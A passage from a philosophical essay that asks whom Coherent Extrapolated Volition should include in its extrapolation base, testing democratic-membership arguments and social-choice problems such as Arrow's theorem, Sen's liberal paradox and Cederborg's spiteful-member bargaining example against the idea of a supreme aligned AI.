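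If being subject to the AI's power were enough, Ines would clearly belong in the base. But the principle requires that people help to make the decisions that bind them, and being modelled doesn't obviously count. A defender of CEV could point to the first half of Abizadeh's statement and say that the AI's power would conform to a collective will, perhaps more closely than any government's does. But that would not give anyone a say in the sense Abizadeh means. Similarly, a stranger whose diary a novelist bases a character on has shaped the book, perhaps more than the editor has, without writing any of it.

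Andrić uses an example to show why it matters who decided that people would be bound by a law. Bureaucracia has detailed traffic laws. To save effort, the people of Lazyland pass a law saying that Bureaucracia's traffic laws apply in Lazyland too. Bureaucracia is now about to vote on a speed limit, and the Lazylanders want to vote against it. The result would legally bind them, but Andrić thinks they have no right to take part, because they are bound only through their own decision. He reaches the same conclusion if Bureaucracian police patrol Lazyland's roads by agreement and fine people there. The Lazylanders can solve their problem by repealing their own law.

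He offers the case as a counterexample to the all-subjected principle, but it also suggests when living under an AI might be compatible with self-rule. If humanity had voted to adopt whatever rules the AI worked out, and could repeal that decision, people would be in much the same position as the Lazylanders, and the AI could rule them without their taking part in each decision. Under CEV as proposed, living people do not adopt the arrangement and cannot vote to repeal it.

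Valentini would say that this expects too much of participation. She may keep a stranger out of her flat, and the police may help her, though the stranger had no part in her decision. A teacher has authority over her pupils' exams without giving them a vote on the questions. Even in elections, Valentini finds it unclear how taking part preserves the autonomy of an outvoted minority. She thinks it more likely that participation expresses their equal status and gives them a sense of ownership over political institutions.

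These are good objections to a universal rule, but a supreme AI would do much more than keep strangers out of flats. Its decisions might determine what rights people have. The argument from self-rule then gives Ines, as well as everyone in the base, a reason to object to the AI, but it doesn't give her a reason to want her volition extrapolated.

A weaker reading may still help Ines somewhat. Arrhenius suggests treating subjection to a law as one way of being affected by it, and *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) proposes something similar to avoid the principle's difficulties. If that is right, the AI's rule over Ines is a particularly important effect on her interests, which strengthens her all-affected argument without her having to claim that she helped write the rules.

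### She will rank below her neighbours

If builders include Ines's neighbours in the target and leave her out, the neighbours' wishes help determine how she lives, but hers don't affect how they live. The AI might treat her very kindly because the neighbours are fond of her. She could still complain that they have become her superiors, as a servant in a generous household might.

This is an argument from relational equality, the view that people should be able to live together without some being above others. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that a concern to avoid inferiority underlies much of our political thinking, including our support for democracy. In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) denies that the case for democracy rests on giving people what they want or making them self-governing. If he is right, giving people what they wanted would not be enough to give even a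 perfectly accurate CEV the main thing that makes democracy valuable.

The argument does support adding Ines to a base that already contains her neighbours. With equal weight, she would no longer rank below them in what the AI counts, and she would not have to do anything to gain that position. But emptying the base would also remove the inequality, because an AI that followed a fixed rulebook and counted nobody's wishes would not place any of them above the others. Relational equality therefore gives the builders a strong reason not to include people selectively, but no reason to extrapolate anyone's volition.

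It is harder to say whether Ines would have a superior if everyone were in the base and no living person ruled. If the AI is just a complicated mechanism, she may be like someone who lives beside a volcano, which severely restricts her life but is not her superior. If the AI is an agent that gives orders and has aims of its own, she seems more like the subject of an absolute monarch, who is not her equal even if all his subjects are equal to one another. CEV's AI is not supposed to have aims of its own, but people might still reasonably mind obeying something that nobody could answer back to.

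The builders are clearer candidates for superiors. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that if an AI's built-in constraints coerce its users, the main coercer is the person or organisation that chose those constraints, and the AI is only the means. This seems right about a company that can quickly change its product. It is less clearly right about builders who have launched an AI they can no longer control. Like someone who floods a valley with a dam he cannot reopen, they may have wronged the people affected without continuing to rule them.

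The complaint about having a superior is therefore weaker after launch, but it still applies. A few people will have chosen the idealisations and the rule for combining volitions, and everybody else will have to accept their choice. Ines isn't their equal in deciding what to calculate, even if the calculation counts her equally. The contributors' veto proposed on Arbital's page would make this inequality worse, because the AI would consult a privileged group's volitions after everyone else's.

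### The right to decide and the right decision

All four arguments concern who should count, and none of them guarantees a good decision. Valentini asks who should decide, how they should decide, and what they should choose. If Marc is giving money to charity, he should choose the charity because the money is his. He should consider how effective the charities are, and some will be worthier than others. If he thinks carefully and still picks a poor one, he has made a mistake, although he was entitled to make the choice.

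She treats democracy as one answer to the question of who should decide. Equal votes and fair elections are justified where they promote things such as stability, basic rights and equal standing, which they may do in one country but not in another. She therefore doubts that being affected, being subject to power or sharing a culture is a general test of who should decide. When the all-affected principle picks out the right people, she thinks other values usually justify the same choice.

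A defender of CEV could welcome this, because if elections are justified by what they achieve and express in particular circumstances, something else might do better once a very capable AI exists. But the equal standing and sense of ownership that Valentini mentions come partly from participating, so the defender would have to show that the AI's better decisions make up for losing them.

*Membership within and beyond Borders* (Carens 2024) also distinguishes the right to make a decision from whether the decision is morally acceptable. A democracy can include everyone it should and still act unjustly, and an official might impose an excellent policy that she had no right to impose.

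CEV tends to merge the question of whether a decision is right with the question of who is entitled to make it. Suppose the residents of a town vote to close their library and would regret it within a year. Someone who thinks the decision belongs to them can say that they were wrong but entitled to close it. An AI following CEV looks for what they would have decided with more knowledge and better judgement, finds that they would have kept the library, and treats that as their wish. It corrects their decision as part of finding out what they decided, so they cannot make a wrong decision that still counts as theirs.

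Yudkowsky and the Arbital editors still distinguish what people would want from what is right. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that CEV has moral authority, and the editors worry that extrapolated humanity might allow slavery. But CEV nearly erases the distinction between what is up to people and what would be correct by their own improved standards. Estlund calls superior rule by the wise "epistocracy" and takes seriously the possibility that democrats have no answer to its appeal. CEV is an unusual form of epistocracy in which people are ruled by wiser versions of themselves. That makes it more attractive than rule by experts, but it still takes decisions away from the people who are alive now.

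Carens also warns that asking who has a say can distract from the options available. In Nozick's example of a woman with four suitors, everyone agrees the choice is hers. But Nozick was writing in the early 1970s, when she could not legally marry another woman and staying single carried heavy penalties. Ines's argument with the builders has the same limitation. By the time she asks to join the base, they have already decided to create a supreme AI, which she may consider the more important decision.

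Carens would rule out some options no matter who took part in the decision. He discusses proposals to admit more temporary workers to rich countries if they accept fewer rights. Many workers might agree, but he does not think their consent would make the policy permissible, because "desperate people will agree to almost anything." Similarly, adding a billion people to an extrapolation base would not make slavery acceptable if the larger base still wanted it. Carens's view gives builders a reason to set some limits in advance, which Yudkowsky refused to do.

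### Which reasons for democratic alignment a base could satisfy

Steingrüber and Baum ask what could justify letting the people affected by an AI decide its norms, rather than leaving the decision to moral experts. They mean AI systems in general, such as a shopping assistant or a self-driving car. If experts could prove that a rule was correct, that might justify imposing it. But no such proof is available, because people disagree about what is right and even about whether there is a single right answer. Supporters of democratic alignment hope that giving everyone a say can provide a political justification instead.

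Some arguments for inclusion are instrumental, meaning they concern results. One is that people know better than experts what is good for them, so an AI will serve them better if they choose its norms. Including people in the extrapolation base could also serve their interests, and might do so better than a vote, because people sometimes vote against their own interests. Steingrüber and Baum insist that supporters must show people would be better off than under the experts' rules. Defenders of CEV must show the same.

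Another instrumental reason for inclusion is the wisdom of crowds. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of a large group is almost certain to choose the correct answer if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and judges independently. Steingrüber and Baum think these conditions rarely hold in real life, although weaker ones may sometimes hold. An extrapolation base has the further problem that a single AI models everyone in it. If the AI misunderstands how grief changes people, it may make the same mistake about a billion of them, and their agreement will not be evidence that it is right. In any case, the theorem applies when people are judging a fact that doesn't depend on what they think. In CEV, the AI is trying to find out people's volitions themselves, so extrapolating more people changes the right answer instead of providing better evidence about it.

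The non-instrumental reasons for inclusion are that, without it, experts would have illegitimate authority over people or would illegitimately coerce them. Authority is the power to give people reasons to act by issuing commands. Steingrüber and Baum think coercion is the more pressing worry, because an AI can restrict people without commanding anything, as when a self-driving car won't exceed a certain speed.

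They don't think every restriction is coercive. If an assistant refuses to buy meat, its user can use another assistant or go to the shop herself. The refusal becomes coercive if everyone has to shop through that assistant, or if avoiding it is very burdensome. Experts can therefore avoid coercing people by making sure that several AIs with different norms are always available. This remedy isn't possible under a singleton, which strengthens the case for a democratic justification.

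A base doesn't supply that justification, since its members neither vote nor deliberate on the AI's norms. It might supply another kind of justification that Steingrüber and Baum mention. When people are unsure which moral theory is true, they can weight each theory by its plausibility and choose the action that scores best overall. An AI could treat people's extrapolated views as evidence for setting those weights. If the method is sound, it gives the builders a reason to follow the result. But experts could use the same method without consulting the public, so it doesn't make the arrangement democratic.

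Someone has to justify the rules of a democratic vote or debate before anyone can use its result to justify the AI's norms, and people who disagree deeply may reject those rules. CEV has the same problem with its idealisations. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people might agree on so little that experts would have to add further norms, which would bring back the coercion. In principle, CEV would coerce people less, since the AI is supposed to leave alone whatever their volitions don't agree on, but it might also leave serious problems unsolved.

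Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and public participation in at least some settings, with safeguards against one AI having a monopoly. CEV's builders could adopt part of this. Before settling the design, they could ask people, including Ines, which idealisations they would accept, and still extrapolate everyone afterwards. Guarding against monopoly would be a larger change, because it would mean not building a singleton.

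## Arguments about membership that depend on taking part

Ines's complaints concern what the AI would do to her and how she would rank among her neighbours. Theorists have made other arguments about who belongs to the demos, based on what its members have to do. Voters judge proposals, listen to one another and live with their defeats until the next election. Members of an extrapolation base do none of these things, so most of these arguments should not apply to them. But some still raise problems for whoever designs the base.

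### Judging for oneself

Ines has a six-month-old son, Rui, and few people think he should vote. He can't understand a ballot paper, and if the law gave him a vote, Ines would in practice have two. Some adults with severe cognitive impairments are in a similar position. One reason for excluding them is that everybody lives with the result of an election, so everybody has an interest in voters understanding what they are voting on. Another is that a vote is of little use to someone who can't form a view about what is being decided.

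Neither reason implies that Rui matters less. The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra, whom Miller quotes, distinguishes being entitled to just treatment by a group from being entitled to take part in its decisions. He has outsiders in mind, but the distinction applies to babies too. A council that closes the only children's ward in the area may wrong Rui, though nobody thinks he was entitled to a seat on the council.

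In Bowman's collection, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg ask what kind of being can belong to a demos. They argue that being affected by a decision, or subject to it, can't be enough. A member must also be a moral patient, meaning sentient or conscious, and an agent. They consider three accounts of agency: having a certain legal status, being able to comply with the law, and being able to recognise an authority as legitimate. They think it far from clear that any AI will ever meet these conditions. Rui is sentient, but he can't yet comply with a law or recognise an authority.

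The usual case for a minimum voting age is no reason to leave Rui out of the base. It makes sense to require agency in a body whose members act, but the AI can model Rui while he sleeps, just as it can model Fred. His poor judgement also doesn't endanger other people as it would in an election, for the same reason that a base needs no educational test.

It may not even be a reason to leave Rui without a vote, if somebody else can cast it for him. Arrhenius, also in Bowman's collection, imagines giving a "guardian angel" to each person who can't use a vote properly, including people not yet born. The angel votes for whichever option best serves that person's interests. Rui's angel could easily vote in a referendum on clean water, because she only has to know what is good for him. Under CEV, the AI has the much stranger task of working out what Rui, a baby, would want on reflection.

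### Extrapolating a baby

When Fred asked for the wrong box, the helper had to correct only one belief, because Fred already wanted the diamond. Rui, at six months, wants milk, warmth and his mother. For him to have an opinion about how an AI should run the world, the AI would have to give him a language, many facts and some idea of right and wrong, and his mind at that age does not determine which ones. Yudkowsky notices this problem and says that the idea that a baby is destined to become an ordinary human being is contained only in "genes and human parents", not in the baby's own psychology.

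The designers could tell the AI to enlarge what is already in Rui's mind, which might produce the super-infant that Yudkowsky feared. They could instead have it model Rui growing up, but then the AI would have to assume an upbringing. It might raise the modelled Rui with Ines, with a family picked at random, or with the most loving parents it can imagine. The resulting adults could disagree about religion, animals and how far to trust an AI.

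The difference between Fred and Rui is easier to see if we treat the extrapolated volition as the output of a function, V = E(m), where m is the person's mind and E is the idealisation. For an adult making a fairly simple choice, V depends mostly on m. Any reasonable E gives Fred box B, but replacing Fred with someone who dislikes diamonds changes the answer. For Rui, V probably depends mostly on E. Replacing him with the baby in the next cot might change V a little, since babies differ in temperament, but replacing the upbringing that E assumes could change it completely. If the AI raised a thousand modelled babies in the same imagined home, adding them to the base would be rather like giving that home a thousand votes.

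Parents also shape their children, and we don't say that a grown woman's vote belongs to her mother. This is a fair objection, but the woman had only one upbringing, and she lived through it and could rebel against it. Rui could have many upbringings, and the designers would choose among them for someone who hasn't lived through any.

The problem extends beyond babies. Yudkowsky says that after a long education, different possible future versions of the hunter-gatherer Fred would probably write different AIs. Fred at least begins with a language, friends and opinions, which limit how his education could change him.

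CEV could deal with this by extrapolating Rui through many upbringings. His wishes would then vary widely, so most of them would carry little weight. The exceptions would be wishes that nearly every grown-up Rui shared, such as that somebody should feed him and keep him out of pain. This would treat the baby humanely and avoid the super-infant. But Rui would then have much less influence than Ines, despite his equal place in the base. Including him would also achieve roughly what the builders could have achieved by telling the AI to look after babies.

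Yudkowsky worries that if the AI extrapolated people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease individually, they might turn out to lack the moral and social complexity to want rescue in the sense that most of us mean. For a retired chemistry teacher with advanced Alzheimer's, the AI could start from her mind as it is now or try to reconstruct it as it was when she taught. The second choice probably respects her more, but it means extrapolating a mind that no longer exists, which the designers refuse to do for the dead.

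### Extrapolating a hen

Adrià Moret proposed in 2023 that the base should include sentient non-humans. The designers would leave that decision to a later round. A hen's inability to vote gives them no further reason to wait, because Rui can't vote either. Sentience is also a more plausible test for membership than having goals, because the game-playing program AlphaZero pursues a goal when it plays chess, and few people would want to extrapolate its volition.

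Idealising a hen slightly is easy enough. If a caged hen knew that there was an open door behind her, she would presumably walk through it. It is much less clear what she would want if she understood the economics of egg production, because a mind that could understand that would hardly be a hen's. The clause about being "more the people we wished we were" probably doesn't apply to hens either, since they don't seem to have wishes about what they should be like.

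Yudkowsky's measure of distance gives some reason for caution here, since nobody can explain anything to a hen. Any wish beyond the ones she already has must count as very distant and should mostly serve as a warning. The same is true of Rui.

It would make sense to idealise hens lightly and people more heavily, because the AI would then rely only on wishes that hens actually have. The designers would still have to decide how a hen's wish compares in strength with a person's. Arrhenius gives each guardian angel votes in proportion to what the person or animal she represents has at stake. Under this rule, if a change in farming would cause 1,000 people to lose 20 points of welfare each and 50,000 hens to gain 1 point each, the hens' angels would win by 50,000 votes to 20,000.

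In Arrhenius's own example in Bowman's collection, a huge future population whose lives are barely worth living can outvote a much smaller one whose lives are excellent. He says one could either reject the scheme for this reason or accept the result. The outcome of the vote also depends on whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. If it can't, people who would exist under only one of the options have nothing at stake, so their angels have no reason to prefer either, and people alive today would probably decide most questions. An angel can't find the answer by studying her charge more closely, so the designers have to supply it.

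An AI whose extrapolation base includes only humans might still protect hens. Yudkowsky lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the ordinary practices that people might one day see as a crime. A hen's protection would then depend on what humans came to want for her, as it does now. Moret's proposal would give her a claim of her own, though the designers would have decided much of what she is taken to want beyond leaving the cage.

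### Trust between members

A town is deciding whether to build a flood wall that would protect houses in the valley and be partly paid for by people on the hill. Miller gives two reasons why the decision will go better if residents feel some solidarity. If the hill residents lose the vote, they will pay more willingly because they expect the valley residents to accept other decisions that go against them. And if the valley residents have a majority, they are less likely to choose the most expensive wall and make the hill residents pay for it.

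Song defines solidarity as mutual concern, in which people give one another's interests some weight for their own sake. She thinks a democracy needs it because citizens have to deliberate as well as vote, so they must try to understand each other and be willing to moderate their demands. This can justify limiting a demos to people who trust one another or could come to do so. Miller describes a disagreement about whether almost any group can develop such trust by cooperating for long enough or needs a shared identity first.

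A supreme AI could do without most of this. It can build the wall whether or not the people on the hill will pay, and it can find out how frightened the people in the valley are without anyone having to listen to them. Its builders therefore can't exclude Ines because her neighbours don't trust her. But solidarity would still affect what the AI found. CEV acts where people's wishes agree, and if all the residents cared only about their own houses, their wishes might agree on very little.

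The clause "had grown up farther together" might supply the missing concern. Yudkowsky hopes that modelling people's influence on one another will capture the social forces that make them nicer. He would let the model leave out some influences, and says, for example, that it might not search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. In the model, the people of the hill and the valley could come to care about each other even if they don't today.

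A model that only predicted what would happen might give a worse result, since another fifty years together could leave the hill and valley residents hating each other. Yudkowsky considers a case in which a selfish 80 per cent of humanity would make sure that the other 20 per cent "also grew into selfish bastards". If the AI models only the influences that improve people, someone has to decide which influences those are. He would answer that people's own wish to be better settles this. That works where people roughly agree about what being better means, but people in a divided town may not agree.

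Song also thinks that members of a demos need equal opportunities to influence its decisions, and she lists unequal money, knowledge and motivation as obstacles. Motivation depends partly on spare time. Ines works nights and never gets to a public meeting. That doesn't matter in a base, because being modelled takes none of her time. But if the AI accurately models how people influence one another, a newspaper owner may persuade millions of people while Ines persuades only her sister. The AI would then give everyone's opinions equal weight, even though a few people had done much more than others to shape them. The designers could give everyone the same audience in the model, but real people would not have grown up that way.

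Even a perfect simulation would not change the real residents. The modelled hill people spent years with the valley people and learned to accept the wall, whereas the real ones find it being built and still think the valley people are greedy. In a democracy, the people who work out a compromise are usually among those who have to live with it. The real residents will need some trust to go on living in the same town, even though the AI can reach a decision without it.

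### A demos that keeps its members

If everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it, each decision seems to need a different electorate. Ines and her neighbour might both vote on fishing limits, while only she votes on working hours and only he votes on rents. Theuns, in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, calls such electorates "floating demoi" and argues that people could not rule themselves through them.

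His argument is largely about how anyone would enforce the rules. Each rule would bind only the group that made it, so either every rule would need its own police force, or one force would have to apply a different set of rules to each person. People couldn't easily tell which rules a neighbour had to follow. Someone hiring a plumber might first have to work out which electorates they both belonged to. Robert Dahl worried that nobody would have the time and energy to follow so many different units of government.

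Dahl's worry doesn't apply to a base, because Ines doesn't have to follow anything. Theuns's worry about enforcement is also much smaller, because an AI could consult different groups about different questions and still give everyone the same rules, which it could explain in advance. And no one has to sit through the same debate twice when half the members are new.

Changing the members would still cause some trouble even if nobody deliberated. In the version of CEV that resembles a parliament, Ines can give way on what she hardly cares about in return for influence over what she cares about most. If the AI leaves her out when it considers fishing, she has nothing to give up there in return for shorter working hours. Separate bases might also produce results that conflict. The people in one base could want a larger harbour while those in another want to close the fishery that uses it. A single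 base might contain the same conflict, but then the AI could see that the same people wanted both and work out which they cared about more.

Another of Theuns's objections applies almost unchanged to a base. Even if theorists found the right test for membership, someone would have to apply it to hard cases, and he regards that as a political decision that itself needs justifying. Including all living humans makes hard cases rarer, but the builders would still have to decide about a patient in an irreversible coma. Giving that decision to the AI only means they have to define "living" more carefully. Theuns thinks a single global electorate would settle who belongs but leave citizens unable to hold their government to account, and a worldwide base has the same advantage and weakness.

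Miller's point that people who lose one decision can win another applies to members of a base only if the AI keeps consulting the same people. If it does, births and deaths will change the base about as slowly as they change an electorate, and Rui will gradually acquire wishes that depend less on the designers. Even then, the members would not be ruling themselves. The argument was that a demos needs stable membership to rule itself, but stable membership isn't enough.

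### Learning by voting

The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in the nineteenth century that taking part in politics develops the participants. A baker who has to vote on a new sewer, or serve on a parish committee, learns to think about streets he never visits. On this view, inexperience can be a reason to give someone a vote, because she will learn to use it by voting. This conflicts with the argument from competence, at least for people who can learn.

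Being counted in the base can't provide this benefit. The modelled Ines may learn a great deal over fifty simulated years, but the real Ines gets only the result of that learning and knows no more than she did before.

This creates a difficulty for Yudkowsky's planned switch to direct voting. If Mill is right that people become wise partly by making decisions, a long wait under the AI could deprive them of practice. Yudkowsky sees some of this danger, which is partly why he wants people to work out their own philosophies. Members of a town council that kept meeting under the AI would learn something as long as they were free to make mistakes that mattered. If the AI corrected every decision they would later regret, they might learn only that their decisions didn't matter.

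Mill's claim that taking part in public affairs educates people is about cause and effect, and it is easy to exaggerate. Marking a ballot takes a few minutes every few years, and most people probably learn more about public affairs from their jobs and from arguing with friends. The claim is more convincing for juries, councils and committees, where people have to hear evidence and defend an opinion in front of others. While the AI ran, the builders could keep all of these bodies for the sake of the people who served on them, but that would not be a reason to put anyone in the base.

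### Who has a say inside an AI company

The political theorist William Chan uses several of these arguments in *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace*, a 2026 article in a Cambridge journal. He asks whether companies that build AI should give the public an equal part in designing their products or in the internal bodies that oversee them. He concludes that the companies may give outsiders less say than employees.

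Chan accepts that a company's AI affects outsiders, but thinks this justifies only a modest say. Employees have more in common with one another, such as culture and interests. They are also subject to the company's authority, since managers can sideline them or push them out if they disobey. He doubts that outsiders need equal power for decisions to improve, or for outsiders to learn about AI, which they can do elsewhere. He argues that if supporters of wider participation only want companies to listen to outsiders, many already do, for instance by inviting people to test products before release. If supporters want outsiders to have equal power, he thinks they need a much stronger argument than the fact that AI affects everybody.

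Chan thinks the main obstacle to ethical AI is that employees who argue for it have too little power over their superiors. He therefore favours both workplace democracy and control of technology companies by democratic states. He wants the state involved because employees might all prefer profit to safety, and a unanimous vote would only make that bad decision look more legitimate.

The comparison between employees and outsiders is open to doubt. An employee obeys her managers about her own work, but the product she helps to build may govern other people much more than it governs her. A warehouse worker whose employer uses the company's system to set his shifts is an outsider, and avoiding the system may be harder for him than changing jobs would be for an engineer at the company. His claim based on subjection seems at least as good as hers.

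Chan's conclusion concerns who should have equal rights and responsibilities in a firm's decisions, and being included in an extrapolation base gives a person neither. A company run entirely by its employees could decide to build an AI that extrapolates everyone alive, and one governed by a worldwide assembly could decide to extrapolate only its engineers. So even if employees should have more say in choosing the base, it doesn't follow that they should count for more in it.

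His reasons wouldn't support that either. Shared culture matters among colleagues because they have to meet and agree, which members of a base never do. When a company sells an ordinary product, its employees are subject to its decisions and outsiders are not, because outsiders can refuse to use the product. But once a company launches a supreme AI, Ines is as subject to that AI as the engineers who wrote it. She might reasonably use Chan's test to ask for a larger say before the launch, since the decision would no longer be about the company's own affairs.

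The table lists this section's arguments. An argument survives if its premise still gives a reason to include or exclude someone when people do nothing themselves and the AI models them instead.

| Argument | Key premise | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Members must be able to judge for themselves | No, but for babies and animals the idealisation may largely determine the result |
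| Solidarity | Members must trust one another enough to listen and compromise | Not as a reason to exclude anyone, though mutual concern helps wishes to agree |
| Stable membership | The same people must decide together over time | In part, because bargaining across issues and consistent results still favour a steady base |
| Education | Taking part develops the people who do it | No, because only the model learns |
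| Chan's case for employees | Employees share a culture and are subject to the company's managers | No, because it concerns who runs the company |

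## A formal comparison of adding a voter and adding a volition

An electorate and an extrapolation base can contain the same people and still give opposite results. If Ines joins an electorate, she can change a total by at most one vote, and only if she turns out. If designers add her volition to a base, the effect depends on how the AI measures her wishes, how it compares their strength with other people's, and what happens if the members can't agree. The examples use small invented numbers to show how much these rules matter. In them, idealisation leaves everyone's wishes unchanged, so any difference comes from the counting.

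### People who stay at home

A council's decision between plans A and B affects 100 people. Sixty of them vote, and A wins. Most of the 40 who stay home would rather have B.

| | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 35 | 25 |
| Abstainers | 10 | 30 |
| Everyone | 45 | 55 |

An AI that modelled all 100 people and weighted them equally would choose B, because B's lead of 20 among the abstainers exceeds A's lead of 10 among the voters. Nobody has changed their mind, and the law excluded nobody. Giving the vote to 40 more people makes no difference if none of them votes, whereas adding them to the extrapolation base takes effect at once. Compulsory voting would remove most of this gap.

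B isn't obviously the fairer result, because the abstainers may hardly care. If the AI gives each voter a weight of 1 and each abstainer a weight of w, A scores 35 + 10w and B scores 25 + 30w, so B wins only if w is more than ½. At w = ¼, for example, A wins by 37.5 to 32.5, the same winner as in the election. But if the abstainers were working nights, as Ines does, they may care as much as anyone, and then the wrong option wins the election. An accurate model of the abstainers could tell these cases apart, but a vote count can't, because 40 ballots are missing in both.

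### Weak and strong wishes

Yudkowsky suggests that a strong 10 per cent might outweigh a weak 60 per cent. Suppose that in a group of 100, 60 people prefer A with strength 1, 10 prefer B with strength s, and the other 30 have no preference. A wins a vote by 60 to 10. If the AI adds up strengths, A gets 60 and B gets 10s, so B wins if s is more than 6. At a strength of 8, B wins by 80 to 60, and each further supporter of B adds 8 to its total. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proportional voting has a similar effect, though it weights people by their stakes rather than their wishes.

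Knowing how strongly people hold their preferences can also settle questions that a vote leaves open. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020; not the Baum who wrote with Steingrüber) gives the standard example of three people who rank three options. X ranks them A, B, C; Y ranks them B, C, A; and Z ranks them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so no option beats both of the others. But if X and Y only slightly prefer B to C, and Z strongly prefers C, then C might be the best choice.

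The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is general. With three or more options, a rule for combining people's rankings should give a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, and compare any two options only by how people rank those two. The only rules that always meet these conditions make one person a dictator. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies this theorem to AI systems trained on many people's feedback. The theorem covers rules that use rankings alone, so an AI that could compare the strength of people's wishes might avoid the problem.

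That comparison is hard to make, however. Baum imagines one person who thinks nobody may ever pollute heavily and another who thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive. Neither will trade their principle for anything, so the AI might measure two opposing wishes, both infinitely strong. It could cap the strength of every wish, but then it would misrepresent both people.

Putting everyone on a common scale can cause worse problems. One method stretches or shrinks each person's scores until everyone's scores have the same variance, or spread. Thomas Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, describes a man called Bob who wants exactly one outcome and thinks all the others equally worthless. With a million options, an ordinary person might score half of them 1 and half 0, while Bob scores his favourite 1 and the rest 0.

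Bob's scores hardly vary, so the AI has to stretch them a great deal. After stretching, the gap between a good and a bad option is 2 for the ordinary person and about 1,000 for Bob, so he can outweigh about 500 people who all dislike his favourite. His gap is roughly the square root of the number of options, and an AI choosing its own successor would have far more than a million designs to consider. Bob would have only one vote in an election, but Cederborg concludes that here he would defeat billions of ordinary people, whatever he wanted.

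### One spiteful member

The parliament that the Arbital editors borrowed from Bostrom also needs a rule for when bargaining fails. In the original version, delegates negotiate as if a lottery would then make one of them dictator. No lottery takes place, but negotiating as if one would gives a majority some reason to concede, because a minority it ignored might win.

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, pointed out that this rule gives extra power to people who want to hurt others. Yudkowsky agreed, and added a note about the objection to the Arbital page that year. His figures for 100 members, one of them spiteful, are as follows.

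1. A future in which the AI does nothing for anyone is worth 0.
2. If one of the 99 ordinary members became dictator, the result would be worth +1 to the others.
3. If the spiteful member became dictator, it would be worth −100 to them.
4. Each member has a 1 per cent chance, so an ordinary member expects 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

The ordinary members would therefore accept a deal worth nothing to them, since 0 is better than −0.01. The spiteful member could demand all the resources in exchange for not carrying out his threat.

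If p is the spiteful share of the group, the others' expected value is (1 − p) − 100p = 1 − 101p. This is negative when p exceeds 1/101, or about 0.99 per cent, so one spiteful member in 100 is just enough to make it negative. If the spiteful member's rule would be h times as bad as an ordinary member's would be good, the threshold is 1/(1 + h). In a group of five, one spiteful member therefore makes the expected value negative when h exceeds 4.

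The figure of −0.01 is the worst deal that the others would accept. They might hold out for more, and the spiteful member also risks losing the lottery. But the limit falls quickly as his wishes become nastier. If his rule were worth −1,000,000 to the others, they would expect −9,999.01 from a failure to agree, so they would prefer a certain punishment worth −9,000 each. In Cederborg's own example, a few fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. The heretics' delegates vote for a lesser punishment to avoid a small chance of the worst one. The lesser punishment can be almost unimaginably bad if the AI can devise something far worse.

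Small parties sometimes have a similar hold over parliaments. A party with 2 seats out of 100 can demand a great deal if the rest split 49 to 49, but it loses that power if the two large parties work together. The spiteful member keeps his power even when the other 99 agree about everything, because they still fear the lottery.

Cederborg thinks the lottery causes little trouble in Bostrom's original parliament, where the delegates represent one person's moral theories. The delegates may disagree about lying, but it would be surprising if one of them wanted the others to suffer. But among billions of people, some will certainly want to hurt others.

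### Changing what happens when bargaining fails

Being in the base doesn't by itself give the spiteful member this power. The table keeps all 100 members and changes only the rule for when they can't agree. The last two columns show each ordinary member's expected value, first if being ruled by the spiteful member is worth −100 and then if it is worth −1,000,000.

| If bargaining fails | At −100 | At −1,000,000 |
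|---|---|---|
| A lottery picks a dictator | −0.01 | −9,999.01 |
| A lottery picks a dictator, who may not leave anyone worse off than 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The AI does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The majority decides | 1 | 1 |

Under the last three rules, the threat doesn't grow as his wishes get worse. Someone could still object to including him, but the designers wouldn't have to exclude him on numerical grounds. Yudkowsky accepts that Cederborg's objection is more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He adds that anyone who can't reliably notice such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

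Majority rule does best in the table because the 99 ordinary members want the same thing. Cederborg also considers a solid majority of 51 per cent who think it would be mildly nice to hurt the other 49 per cent. If each of 51 people gains 1 and each of 49 loses 100, the losses total 4,900 and the gains only 51, but the majority still wins the vote. In ordinary politics, courts might stop the majority, and its members would have to worry about civil war. A very powerful AI could carry out their wish at no risk to them.

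The lottery protects the 49 per cent in this case, because a majority with only a weak desire to hurt people would give it up to avoid being ignored by a dictator from the minority. If designers drop the lottery to stop a few fanatics and let the majority decide, they also remove the minority's protection against everyone else.

A protected right, by contrast, takes some choices away from the group. Mishra quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who says that if you would rather have pink walls than white, society should let you have them even if most people want yours white. Under majority rule, your neighbours' votes would decide the colour.

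Sen also proved that rights can conflict with unanimous preferences. In his example, two men called Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If Prude has a right not to read the book and Lewd has a right to read it, Lewd ends up reading it, even though both men would prefer that Prude did. The designers have to override either one man's right or a preference that both men share.

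The conflict arises because each man has wishes about what the other reads. Under Cederborg's proposed repair for CEV, the AI would ignore a wish about a person unless the wish counted as concern for that person's well-being or that person approved of counting it. Lewd could then read his book, and the heretics would have nothing to fear from the lottery, because the fanatics' wish to punish them would not count.

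The exception for well-being may readmit some of these wishes. Prude might sincerely believe that the novel would corrupt Lewd, and a fanatic might believe that punishment saves souls. Cederborg says that any common-sense reading of the rule would deal with his example. That seems right for endless torture, but the designers would still have to decide whether Prude's concern counts.

### Whether every AI that serves a group has this problem

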